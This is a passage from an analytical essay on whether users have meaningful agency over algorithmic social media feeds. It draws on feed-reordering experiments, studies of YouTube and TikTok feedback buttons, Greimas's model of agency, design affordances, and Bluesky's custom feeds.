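In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. They gave 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives included some that promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines and one that added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose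 by 0.32 minutes on X. Well-being and news knowledge did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These effects are small, but they may understate what a platform could do, because the extension worked only in desktop browsers, not on phones. Still, they are far from what would be expected if viewers simply executed a programme, and fit better with Carrigan's point that platforms steer people statistically and often crudely.

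The alternative rankings did not give users more agency either, even though the researchers meant well. Participants had agreed to take part, but they did not know which ranking they had and could not choose one. Like the weight on the hotel key, a ranking can make people kinder to their opponents without anyone reflecting on it. Someone who wants less polarisation may therefore judge the experiment quite differently from someone who wants more human agency.

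### People who push back

Users mostly appear passive in the experiments, but ethnographers who spend time with them tend to find them more active. In *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré studied food couriers, people building a following on Instagram, and political activists. Couriers use private chat groups to compare notes on how the app assigns orders. Instagram users form "pods", whose members agree to like and comment on one another's posts so that the ranking software will treat them as popular.

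Julia Velkova and Anne Kaun describe a more public case in *Algorithmic resistance* (2021). Johanna Burai, a Swedish designer, searched Google for pictures of hands and found almost only white ones. She photographed hands of other colours and asked people to share and link to the pictures so that Google would rank them higher. Velkova and Kaun call this repair, but they also call it complicit, because Burai used the search engine's power for a different end without disputing it.

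These people notice the system, form a theory of how it works and act on the theory. That is agency by Couldry's standard, and their actions often have an effect. If the claim were that users have only the appearance of agency, a few such cases would refute it.

However, the premise is only that users mostly have the appearance of agency, and resistance is weaker evidence against that. Couriers and Instagram creators have good reason to study the algorithm, because they earn money or attention from it, and they have colleagues to study it with. Someone who watches videos on the bus has neither the incentive nor the colleagues. Successful tricks may also leave the system's rules unchanged. A pod gets its members' posts seen, but Instagram still decides that likes and comments count, and it can change that overnight. Pop Stefanija cites Bonini and Treré in support of her view, because they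 too think that people can resist, repair and manipulate algorithmic systems only to a degree.

The two camps disagree less about the facts than their vocabulary suggests. One studies people with a motive to resist and the other describes routine use, but neither has measured how common either situation is. The claim that users mostly have only the appearance of agency when they scroll is therefore only a reasonable guess.

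### Whether anything could count against the claim

Suppose an Instagram creator posts every evening at seven because she believes the algorithm favours posts made at that hour. Bonini and Treré could call this a tactic. Pop Stefanija draws on scholars who describe people regulating themselves to meet what they think an algorithm requires, and that description fits the creator equally well. If a critic can choose the description after the event, then obeying the feed shows that it steers people, gaming it shows that they have internalised its requirements, and no behaviour could show that they are free of it.

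The idea that systems absorb their misfires carries the same danger. When a viewer rejects a video, the system uses the refusal to choose the next one. This gives the viewer some influence over what he sees, though it can also make even refusal seem to serve the system. The test accounts that pressed "Not Interested" saw fewer unwanted videos because TikTok's software used their feedback, and users would have less control if it ignored them.

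Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, share the worry that smart technology makes people predictable and, worse, programmable. They also complain that such claims "remain untested" because the public considers them alarmist. Predictability would be fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor sign of lost agency. A woman who always repays her debts, for example, is predictable because she has thought about what she owes to others. Programmability is a better sign, since it means that somebody can change what people do by rearranging their surroundings, without giving them a reason. Experiments that reorder feeds test this, since they could have found that reordering had no effect.

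A person who stops sharing an account's posts may have changed his mind or may no longer see them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to distinguish the two. It estimates that a chronological feed would lower engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, although engagement would rise in about a third of the months studied. Users would also spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already followed. In that model, the effect comes entirely from changing what people see, while their connections stay the same.

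None of the feed experiments measured whether participants would endorse the feed's effects on them. A researcher could test this by building on Gauthier and colleagues' design. They could show participants the accounts they began to follow under the ranked feed, explain how the ranking had brought those accounts to their attention, and let them edit the list. If most people kept most of the accounts, it would be hard to argue that they had only the appearance of choice. If they dropped many, the share they dropped would give researchers a measure of as-if agency to compare across platforms. A critic might still object that the feed had also shaped the participants' edits. But someone who raises this objection to every possible result can no longer explain how a better feed would differ from a worse one.

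## What agency needs in order to be meaningful

On this argument, a feed is better when its users can do more about it. Pop Stefanija divides this ability into four steps borrowed from Greimas: wanting or having to act, knowing how, being able to, and doing it. Greimas devised the sequence to analyse stories, but she uses it as a prescription, so that a designer or lawmaker who finds people with only as-if agency can ask which step is missing.

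Greimas calls the first three steps competence and the last one performance. He puts competence first because he thinks performance requires it, whereas a person can be competent to do something without doing it.

### Salima's toaster

In Doctorow's *Unauthorized Bread* (2020), Salima, a refugee in subsidised housing in Boston, has a toaster that accepts only bread sold by its maker, Boulangism. She discovers that the company has failed when the toaster rejects her bread, and she later unlocks the toaster.

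**Choice or necessity.** Salima's toaster worked while Boulangism was in business, so she had little reason to tamper with it until the company went bankrupt.

**Knowing.** Salima needs to know that a software lock is stopping her and how to remove it. In Greimas's theory, a person can be given knowledge by its owner or a helper, or can get it by trickery. Boulangism never told its customers how to remove the lock, so Salima needs the darknet manuals.

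**Being able.** The manuals are useless without the right tools and the skill to use them.

**Doing.** She unlocks the toaster and makes toast. The experience also changes her, "though she couldn't quite say how at first".

Pop Stefanija treats Salima's discovery of the hidden knowledge as the crucial event in the story. The bankruptcy seems just as important, since Salima had no reason to look for a manual until the toaster failed. Pop Stefanija's emphasis on knowledge is hard to reconcile with her complaint that other remedies neglect whether people want to act.

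The story also shows a risk that the sequence leaves out. Salima has wanted, known, been able and done, but she could still lose everything she gained. She goes on to lead a mass unlocking of appliances in her building, and according to EFF, a digital rights group that Doctorow advises, this puts her and others at risk of eviction, deportation and prosecution under an American copyright law.

### Being able, and being able not to

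Greimas distinguishes four forms of ability. They come from asking whether a person can do something and, separately, whether she can leave it undone.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can she do it? | Freedom | Powerlessness |
| Can she leave it undone? | Independence | Submission |

Before the bankruptcy, Salima could make toast only by buying Boulangism's bread, which is submission. Afterwards she could not make toast at all, which is powerlessness. The unlocked toaster gives her freedom, because she can toast any bread, and independence, because she doesn't have to buy from any particular seller.

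"Freedom" has a narrower meaning here than freedom from another's will. It means only that a person can do the thing in question.

A design can improve one row of the table without changing the other. A feed that lets people choose topics but not refuse profiling gives them some freedom but keeps them in submission. The mother whose Child Benefit stopped fared badly on both. She could not keep her travel records out of the data match, and at first she had no quick way to correct what officials inferred from them.

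### Wanting to act

Pop Stefanija lists several reasons why people might not want to act. Some do not know that software has selected what they see. Others know but have concluded they can do nothing about it, which she calls algorithmic resignation. In her studies, showing participants how the software worked helped only to a limited extent, and they also needed a personal stake.

This supports the premise that people must want to act, but the premise should require only that they have a real opportunity to form that wish. An arrangement does not fail because many people never form it. A viewer who never touches the controls may be resigned, or may simply like the feed. Pop Stefanija's definition allows for this by describing agency as a practice that people "may or may not" carry out, and independence in Greimas's sense includes the ability to leave things alone.

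Pop Stefanija also wants to add some compulsion. Greimas requires either wanting to or having to, but she thinks both should be present. Her example is a law requiring platforms to include features that nudge people to reflect and decide more slowly. But these features would still be nudges, and the weighted hotel key changed behaviour effectively without involving anyone's judgement. They would be easier to defend if users could see what they were for and switch them off.

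It is harder to say when a wish is someone's own. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) imagine a woman raised in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict information and assign roles by gender. As an adult she has the means to leave but no desire to. Rubel and colleagues say she lacks "quality of agency", a term they take from the philosopher John Christman, because she never had a fair chance to develop her own values. They add that the example does not entitle anyone to declare a real person's preferences false.

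Prunkl (2023) deals with this by separating two dimensions of autonomy, agency and authenticity. *Autonomy and Algorithms* (2025), which draws on interviews with news editors and technologists, concludes that personalisation can both enhance and impede an audience's autonomy, depending on whether autonomy means freedom of choice, authenticity or responsiveness to reasons. A system cannot certify that a person's wish is authentic, but it can at least show people what has influenced them so that they can reflect on it.

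### A class that wrote repair manuals

Pop Stefanija and Pierson tried to encourage this kind of reflection in a postgraduate course in Brussels. In 2022 they asked 28 students to choose one personalised output, such as an advertisement or a suggested video, find out what produced it, and write a manual for repairing it. Nine pairs and ten individuals wrote 19 manuals over a semester, with two rounds of feedback.

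A student referred to as Irene chose an Instagram advertisement that offered egg donors $200,000. Instagram said she was shown it because she was a woman aged 18 to 25 living in the San Francisco Bay Area. Irene remembered first noticing such advertisements at 19, when she was in serious financial difficulty, and thought they preyed on young women who needed quick cash. Instagram's explanation did not mention money, which to her was the whole point.

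The students' early notes consisted mostly of guesses and questions. Karina, who does not believe in astrology, first asked why Spotify had offered her astrology-themed content, and then how much of the selection was made by people and how much by software. Later drafts drew on privacy policies, company revenues and the flow of data between apps. One pair estimated that the advertisement they had received cost about €3,324. Some students grew noticeably angrier as they learned more.

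The students' proposed repairs included making sponsored posts more conspicuous, improving feedback tools and turning Instagram into a paid service. Some students, however, proposed changing how users behave. After analysing predatory advertising, Irene suggested ignoring the advert and scrolling on. Pop Stefanija and Pierson rightly see a danger of responsibilisation in such proposals.

They also note that nobody proposed abolishing an algorithm, though the instructions allowed it, and suggest that the students saw algorithms as a necessary evil. But some students may have thought the systems worth having. Andres and Elia, for instance, wanted Spotify to profile attentive listeners more accurately so that those listeners would get better service.

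The exercise is decent evidence that people can learn to question a personalised output when they have months to do it and a teacher to help, but much weaker evidence about people in general. These students had chosen the assignment over another, and the researchers collected no information on what they already knew. The course also started from the premise that algorithms are "always broken", which invited criticism. Because the work counted towards a grade, it is unclear whether the students acted because they wanted to or because they had to.

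The study also cannot show lasting change. The students described repairs but had no power to make them, and Pop Stefanija and Pierson do not report what they did with their own feeds after the course.

### Whether the order matters

The students became angry after their research, so their knowledge seems to have come before their desire to act. A person who does not know that software has profiled her can hardly want to do anything about it. Pop Stefanija concedes that either the knowledge or the desire can come first.

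A bigger difficulty is that people often learn by acting. A viewer finds out what "Not Interested" does by pressing it. Salima's first success with an appliance taught her that she could control other appliances, and made her want to.

The four steps work better as conditions that an action has to meet, in whatever order a person meets them. A defender of Greimas could reply that the order is logical, so that doing something presupposes competence even if nobody acquires the parts of competence in sequence. Doing something does presuppose the ability to do it, but not the knowledge, because people sometimes get a result by luck. Knowledge still belongs on the list because a lucky result is not meaningful agency.

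A government would probably do better to require controls whose effects people can see and undo, and let people learn from using them, than to take the order literally and teach people about algorithms before dealing with controls.

### Whose reasons count

Another account of meaningful control began with weapons that can select their own targets. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which no person is responsible. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that keeping a person involved is not enough to close this gap, because the system may work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow.

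Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for a definition of control in the philosophy of free will. They adapted the idea of "guidance control", which is roughly that a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. They arrived at two conditions for machines.

The first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with the usual engineering idea of control, which concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking requires that the machine's behaviour would change if the controller's reasons changed.

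The second is tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral understanding of what it does.

Many feeds are flawed because they give users influence without tracking. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling watches a betting video to the end in dismay. His viewing strongly affects what the feed shows him next, but it would have the same effect if he had enjoyed the video.

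However, a system can track somebody's reasons without tracking those of the people it affects. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, observes that applying the condition means establishing whose moral reasons are relevant, and which. If HMRC restored its payroll check and put a conscientious, well-informed official in charge of the data match, the match might satisfy both conditions while still giving the claimant no say. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to ensure that somebody is in control and morally responsible. That gives the claimant someone to complain to, which is valuable but not the same as agency.

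### Systems that people live with

Some people use algorithmic systems without trying to overcome them. *Who is the algorithm?* (Savolainen, 2023) summarises an article by Savolainen and Minna Ruckenstein about two kinds of relation between people and algorithms. Autonomy requires something different in each.

In an instrumental relation, the algorithm makes decisions in the background and a person tries to work out its rules, as couriers do with the app that assigns their orders. To be autonomous, the person must understand how the system affects their chances and be able to counteract it when it interferes. Savolainen considers such efforts precarious when people make them alone, and thinks effective resistance requires people to organise.

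In an intimate relation with a system, people share private information and use the system to help work out who they are. Many do so gladly, and may give it more data to get better help. Autonomy in such a relation also requires room to form one's own goals and describe oneself. A system reduces that room when it overrides a person's idea of herself with a prediction based on people like her.

Two of the students in Brussels, Marcel and Milagros, made a similar complaint when analysing an advertisement for shaving products. One of them wrote that his gender was the only connection between him and the product. A button to hide the advertisement would have removed it from his screen without changing the assumption behind it. Savolainen accepts some generalisation but thinks it should leave room for individual variation.

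The intimate relation also shows that people need systems to adapt as they change, which the four steps can obscure. Predictions are based on past behaviour, so they tend to hold people to what they used to be. The man who gives up gambling needs to be able to correct his feed without having to keep repeating the correction.

### Feeling in control

Research on human-computer interaction, which designers might look to for guidance, has dealt with agency and autonomy for decades. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers published between 1990 and 2022 and found that only 58 explicitly defined either word. Some papers studied the sensation of having caused an event by pressing a button, while others studied whether people with dementia could go on living as themselves.

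Bennett and colleagues sort these meanings of agency along four lines. Researchers may focus on who causes an outcome or whether it fits a person's identity, on experience or material influence, on timescales of seconds or years, and on independence or reliance on others.

Giving up some control in the short run can give people more agency in the long run. Some people block their own access to distracting websites to pursue longer-term goals. In one study, people with mild cognitive impairment accepted vetoes on risky sites so that they could keep browsing independently for longer. Counting the choices on a screen is therefore a poor way to measure agency.

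The difference between feeling agency and having influence matters even more. In two of the papers, experimenters used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before they could react. When the experimenters delayed the stimulation slightly, people felt more strongly that they had acted, although the machine still acted first. Bennett and colleagues warn that organisations could use such feelings as an "alibi" for giving people less real choice.

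Feeds also have this problem when their controls do nothing. *The illusion of control* (2018) reported that people were more satisfied with a feed when it came with control settings, even if the settings changed nothing, which suggested that a company could please its users with a dummy control. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and found a much smaller effect.

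People may generally be hard to fool with choices that give them no real control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, that tested the common belief that merely choosing something, such as a lottery ticket, makes people feel more likely to win. Choosing rarely had this effect unless it really improved their chances.

So a button that does nothing is less effective at making users feel in control than it once seemed. Asking users whether they feel in charge is still a poor way to judge a control, because an average over thousands of people does not show whether a particular button works. Users can also feel they lack control when they have it. Most participants in the ten-day experiment on X missed a real change in their feeds, and a user may likewise give up on a working control because its effect is slow or hard to see. The TikTok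 experiment used a better method because it measured what the feed did.

### Control that someone can take back

Even a control that passes this test may not be enough. Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who can vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody stops her from voting, but she is not free because he could have refused. The philosopher Philip Pettit says that interference must be "robustly" absent, meaning that it would not occur even if the people with power became less friendly. This is the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, or not being exposed to someone else's arbitrary power.

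Their second example is a voter in a wheelchair who finds only stairs at the polling station. She needs nobody's permission but cannot get in. Rubel and colleagues conclude that freedom requires both non-domination and quality of agency. A person can have plenty of one and lack the other. The oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky had enormous resources but spent nearly a decade in prison after a power struggle with the Russian government.

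TikTok's "Not Interested" button is like the husband's permission, and so is the telephone line HMRC opened for claimants, if the department can close it at any time. Salima is even worse off, because the law supports the lock.

Non-domination allows controls to change, as long as nobody has arbitrary power over them. This answers the objection that no control can last for ever, since companies have to redesign their products and legislatures can repeal even legal rights. A company could still replace a button if it had to follow known rules, give its reasons and answer to somebody able to overrule it. This security comes in degrees. A user who can easily move to a rival service has a little of it even without a law, whereas a claimant has no other service to move to.

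### A checklist

Doing well on one of these tests does not make up for failing another. For example, a person who gets a clear explanation of a decision that nobody can change is still powerless.

1. **Wish.** Can people notice that the system is at work and see what it has to do with them? May they also leave it alone?
2. **Knowledge.** Can they find out what the system has inferred or decided about them, and how to change it?
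3. **Ability.** Can they both act and refuse, with the time, skills and help that they actually have?
4. **Effect.** Does the system's behaviour change in line with their reasons, and stay changed? Has anyone measured this without relying on how users feel?
5. **Security.** Does the control survive if those who run the system would rather withdraw it?
6. **Responsibility.** Is there a person who understands what the system does and has to answer for it when it goes wrong?

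## Building control into the interface

Designers can address several items on this checklist by helping people notice a system, learn how it works, act on it and see what happens. The argument's third premise is roughly that design can supply some of the conditions people lack. Putting a button on a screen doesn't prove this, because users may never find the button or may press it to little effect. Researchers who tested real controls have found both problems.

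### What an object affords

An affordance is what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular user in a particular situation. Stairs allow most voters to enter a polling place, but not a voter in a wheelchair.

In *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), the sociologist Jenny Davis argues that researchers should ask how an object affords something, and for whom, rather than just what it affords. She distinguishes six degrees of affordance, each named by a verb that is shorthand for what designers' decisions do to a user's options.

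| Degree | Meaning | Example from TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design suggests an action | A new user can name topics he likes, or skip the question |
| Demand | The user cannot go on without the action | Some new users must solve a puzzle that screens out bots |
| Encourage | The action is easy | One swipe brings the next video |
| Discourage | The action is possible but awkward | "Not Interested" sits behind a long press or the Share menu |
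| Refuse | The action is impossible | Nobody can "unwatch" a video |
| Allow | The design pushes neither way | A user may open a creator's profile or ignore it |

Kaplan and colleagues came across the question about topics and the puzzle when they created their test accounts.

How much control an interface gives also depends on the user. Davis thinks a person must be able to perceive a function, have the skill and physical ability to use it, and be supported by surrounding norms and institutions. For example, platforms often provide personal data in JSON, a format meant for computer programs. Programmers can read it, but most other people can do little with it.

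Pop Stefanija and Pierson drew on Davis's work for their concept of agency affordances in *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*. Their definition requires both a working function in the infrastructure and a visible control on the screen. Few people will use a function that is hidden in a menu, and a button that isn't connected to the ranking gives them only as-if agency, because pressing it doesn't change the ranking.

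### What 47 students asked for

Pop Stefanija and Pierson used a diary study rather than an ordinary survey to find out which functions people want. They had participants first look at how a platform profiled them, because they feared that people who had never seen this would guess at their answers.

They used the right of access in Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. A person can ask an organisation, without giving a reason, whether it holds data about her. She can also get a copy of the data and find out where they came from, what the organisation uses them for and who receives them.

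Over three months in 2020, each of the 47 students examined a platform on which they already had an account, choosing from Facebook, Google, Instagram, Twitter, Spotify, Netflix, Tinder and TikTok. Each student completed a survey, filed an access request and explored the platform's own tools for showing users their data, recording the process in a diary with 15 set questions. At the end they listed the platform's inferences about them and what they would need to have agency and to trust the platform. They also drew two portraits of themselves, one as they saw themselves and one based on the platform's inferences.

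Pop Stefanija and Pierson report what the students asked for under each of their three headings.

Students wanted to know what data a platform collected, where the data came from, where the platform stored it and who else received it. They also wanted this information to be easier to find.

**Understanding.** Sixty-eight per cent of participants wanted to know how the platform made automated decisions, the most common request here. For example, students wanted to know which of their actions had led to which inferences.

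Students asked most often to be able to delete data, including inferences and copies held by other companies. Requests to add or change data were nearly as common. For the algorithms' outputs, students most wanted to state their own preferences, and next to change the inferences that platforms had already made. Some wanted to reverse a decision.

Deletion topped the students' requests about data, even though the GDPR already gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. The effort involved may have kept them from using this right, since 77 per cent had never filed an access request before, and people cannot ask a company to erase an inference they don't know about.

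The students all came from a single course on data and privacy, and they had the researchers' help, which the less technically skilled among them often needed. The researchers collected no demographic data, partly to protect anonymity and partly because they thought it didn't matter for their purpose. The second reason is odd, given their view that affordances vary from person to person.

The diary also asked students directly for their "requests for agency". Listing a request takes little effort, so the answers show what people who are interested would like to have, but they are weaker evidence of what people would use.

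### The functions proposed

Pop Stefanija and Pierson turned the requests into examples of functions that a platform could build.

The first is discoverability. A platform could put a tab on its home screen that leads to everything it holds about the user, instead of hiding the information in the settings. Even people who never opened the tab would know it was there.

Accessibility means that people with different abilities can use what they find. A platform could offer the same data as a spreadsheet and as JSON, write its policies in plain language, and explain its inferences in short videos.

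Another proposal is deliberate friction, meaning interruptions that make people stop and think. An app might pause before the fifth betting video in a row and explain why it selected that video. TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which is hidden behind a long press, also creates friction, but it slows down people who have already thought about what they want. The effect of friction therefore depends on whether designers use it to slow down watching or objecting, and a company that earns money from viewing has a reason to make objecting harder.

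Finally, people need the power to correct or reverse what the system has inferred, which Pop Stefanija and Pierson call executability or actionability. They write that none of the other functions will matter without it. Their students could see how platforms had profiled them but had no way to reject the profile.

The same functions would make sense outside social media. HMRC could show a Child Benefit claimant the journey she had apparently not returned from, and let her reply that she had cancelled the trip. Her reply would be an agency affordance only if it stopped the suspension of her benefit, or at least made an official review her case.

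### How a click can lose to a habit

A control can be easy to find and still do little, because its effect depends on how the software ranks posts. Ranking software commonly predicts how likely a user is to take various actions, multiplies each prediction by a weight that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results. Suppose that a video app uses this formula, in which P stands for a predicted probability:

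score = 10 × P(watches to the end) + 5 × P(likes) − 20 × P(presses "Not Interested")

The app shows the video with the higher score first. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Video | P(watches) | P(likes) | P(objects) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.30 |
| Betting, at the start | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5.85 |
| Betting, after one "Not Interested" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 4.65 |
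| Betting, after two | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.45 |
| Betting, after two and another full viewing | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 4.45 |

The man who is trying to give up gambling presses "Not Interested" once. In response, the software quadruples its estimate of the chance that he will object to the next betting video. This lowers the video's score by 1.2 points, but it still ranks above the cooking video because his long habit of watching affects the score more than the click does. Objecting has twice the weight of watching to the end, but it is much rarer, so its predicted probability stays low.

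A second click puts cooking first. If he then watches another betting video to the end, betting returns to the top, much as it did for some of the TikTok test accounts.

The engineers could have made one click enough by raising the weight on objections from 20 to 30. The betting video would then score 3.85 after the first click, below the cooking video's 4.20. The button would look the same to him, so he cannot tell from the screen how much his objection counts.

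Real systems are far more complicated, and a click can sometimes outweigh the signal from watching a video. The TikTok test accounts watched each video on the unwanted topic before marking it "Not Interested", yet TikTok still showed them fewer videos on that topic. In ten of fifteen runs, Kaplan and colleagues found that this method led to significantly fewer such videos than skipping them did. TikTok's software evidently gave the click considerable weight, at least in that test.

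### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

The largest test of feed controls with real users is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The study's 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, explains that the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups in which the button did different things. In four groups, pressing it sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a comparison group, it sent nothing. This let the researchers separate the effect of YouTube's controls from ordinary changes in recommendations over time.

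They then paired each video that a volunteer had rejected with the videos that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla reported how many bad recommendations each control prevented, compared with the button that sent nothing:

- "Don't recommend channel": 43 per cent
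- "Remove from watch history": 29 per cent
- "Dislike": 12 per cent
- "Not interested": 11 per cent

Tubefilter (2022) reported rates of bad recommendations of 39 per cent in the comparison group, 35 per cent with "Dislike" or "Not interested", and 28 per cent with removal from the watch history. These rates are high because the researchers used software to select pairs of videos that were likely to be similar. Mozilla estimated that only about 2.3 per cent of all recommendations in the comparison group were bad. The comparison between buttons is still valid, but most of what YouTube recommended did not resemble the rejected video.

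YouTube objected to how the study judged success. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. That objection is fair when a viewer dismisses one political video, but less convincing when someone wants to avoid a whole topic and has no button designed for that.

A second test produced a very different figure for the same button. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or the political right, and then tried 40 times to remove the topic using a single method. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77 per cent, and pressing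 "Don't recommend channel" removed 49 per cent.

The same button prevented 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's study and removed 88 per cent in the study by Liu and colleagues. Differences in how it was used may help explain the gap. Liu and colleagues used automated accounts that did nothing but object repeatedly to one topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and went on using YouTube, so they may well have watched similar videos later. In the invented example, this is roughly the difference between many clicks in a row and one click followed by more viewing. The studies also measured different things, since Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues counted videos on a topic.

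Mozilla found the controls less effective on the recommendations beside a playing video than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues similarly found no significant effect there from any method. A viewer could therefore clear a topic from the homepage and still see it recommended beside a video.

The higher figure shows what the button can do for an unusually patient user. Mozilla's experiment is probably the better guide to what ordinary users get, although its volunteers had chosen to join a project about unwanted recommendations and may have been more dissatisfied than most.

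### Who uses the buttons

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that about 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. In Davis's terms, the design nearly refused them an action that it offered to everyone else. Among those who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 per cent had used it on those recommendations. If people who received unwanted recommendations were about as likely as others to know about the button, somewhat under half of them had ever used it.

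This suggests that not knowing about the button was a bigger obstacle than not wanting to press it. However, having used a button once is an easy standard to meet, and Kuaishou's users rarely report videos even though they can.

People give more feedback when the button is easier to reach. Mozilla's extension let people object with one click, while YouTube's own methods took at least two. Volunteers with the extension's button gave feedback about 80 times per thousand videos watched, compared with 37 times for volunteers without it. This difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data noisy. When Mozilla excluded everyone with more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. People with the easier button did not watch fewer videos, which weakens the case that a more prominent control would drive viewers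 away.

Users' beliefs about the buttons are harder to interpret. DataEthics reports that 39.3 per cent of the people Mozilla surveyed thought YouTube's controls had no effect on their recommendations. They were too pessimistic, since every control in the experiment had some effect. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people who had used "Don't recommend channel" rated its effectiveness 4.1 out of 5, and those who had used "Not interested" rated that control 3.4. This ranking conflicts with the results from the automated accounts but matches those from Mozilla's volunteers, so users may have judged their own experience quite well.

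Such ratings still cannot replace measurement, since even a dummy control can please people slightly. Mozilla's comparison group offers a way to avoid this problem, because a real control has to change the recommendations more than a dummy does, whatever users think of it.

### Changing what happens after the click

A more recent experiment separated the button from the ranking behind it. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Meta that lets users type, say or tap what they want more or less of. A language model, software trained to process and produce text, turns these requests into a written profile of the user's wishes and checks candidate posts against it.

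The system combines two scores for each post:

final score = α × match with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Engagement here means behaviour such as clicking on a post or lingering over it. If α were 0, a user's stated wishes would not affect the order, and if it were 1, the order would depend only on those wishes. The system also removes any post whose match with the stated wishes falls below a set threshold, and no amount of past engagement can bring that post back.

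Meta's older predictions had missed much of what people said they wanted. The software estimated how likely a user was to press "Show Less" on each post, but its estimates barely differed between posts that matched the user's stated preferences and posts that did not. At the 90th percentile, the estimate was 20.8 per cent for matching posts and 19.9 per cent for the others.

Xu and colleagues tested the system for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. To keep the comparison simple, they used only tappable feedback options, which the language model wrote to suit each post. People who wanted to give feedback chose these over fixed options such as "spam" 76 per cent of the time.

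One group got the new options without the new ranking. They clicked 3.3 per cent more than users of the existing system, but their rates of dismissing and disliking posts did not change significantly. Another group got both, and their dismissals fell by 1.7 per cent and their dislikes by 2.7 per cent. This is some of the best evidence on the third premise, because it shows that the new options alone attracted more use without improving the feed, and that changing the ranking as well did improve it.

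The improvements were small. The averages probably include many people who never gave feedback, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Xu and colleagues concede that few users give such feedback and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking. They also measured success by dismissals and dislikes, which are signs of annoyance, and a feed can annoy people less without giving them more control over it.

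The formula also lets Meta's engineers decide how much users' stated wishes count, because they choose α. They could lower α without changing anything users see on the screen.

Users could notice such a change only if they could check what their instructions had done. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a tool that allows this on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. It turns a user's actions in the feed into written preferences and applies them by fixed rules, so that the user can inspect the results. In tests with seven and then ten people, participants used broad settings to choose a direction, actions on individual posts to refine the results, and filters to remove things. Their experience depended more on whether they could verify and repair the outcome than on how many controls they had. The samples are tiny, but the finding fits the larger experiments, in which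 people pressed buttons but could not see the effects.

### Feeds that users choose or write

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) observes that most feed controls remove something from a selection the platform has already made. Since 2023, Bluesky has let people replace the selection itself. Anyone can write a custom feed (a set of rules for choosing and ordering posts) and publish it for others to use. Users can switch feeds without losing their accounts or the people they follow.

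This arrangement is called middleware because independent services stand between the platform and its users. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls Bluesky's custom feeds the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendations. By September 2026, Bluesky had more than 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds.

A single person can run a feed that many people use. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) describes a Bluesky feed that recommends posts liked by people whose likes are similar to the user's. Its creator, who goes by spacecowboy, runs it on a gaming computer in a living room. About 72,000 people use it, which is a large audience for a hobby project but only about one in 600 of Bluesky's users.

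Few custom feeds are this sophisticated. Most select posts by keyword, which makes them hard to distinguish from a hashtag. To learn why, Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two people who built tools for making feeds. Some creators wanted to provide a useful service, such as a reliable news feed, and others wanted to bring a community together. The creator of a feed on a political topic mostly set it up and left it alone, while a team of moderators looked after a feed for scientists.

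Bluesky lets anyone write a feed algorithm, but creators who wanted to improve their feeds often could not. They lacked detailed data on how people used their feeds and received little feedback, and most lacked the technical skill to act on either. Bluesky itself has better access to usage data, and only a handful of creators can build powerful feeds without ready-made tools.

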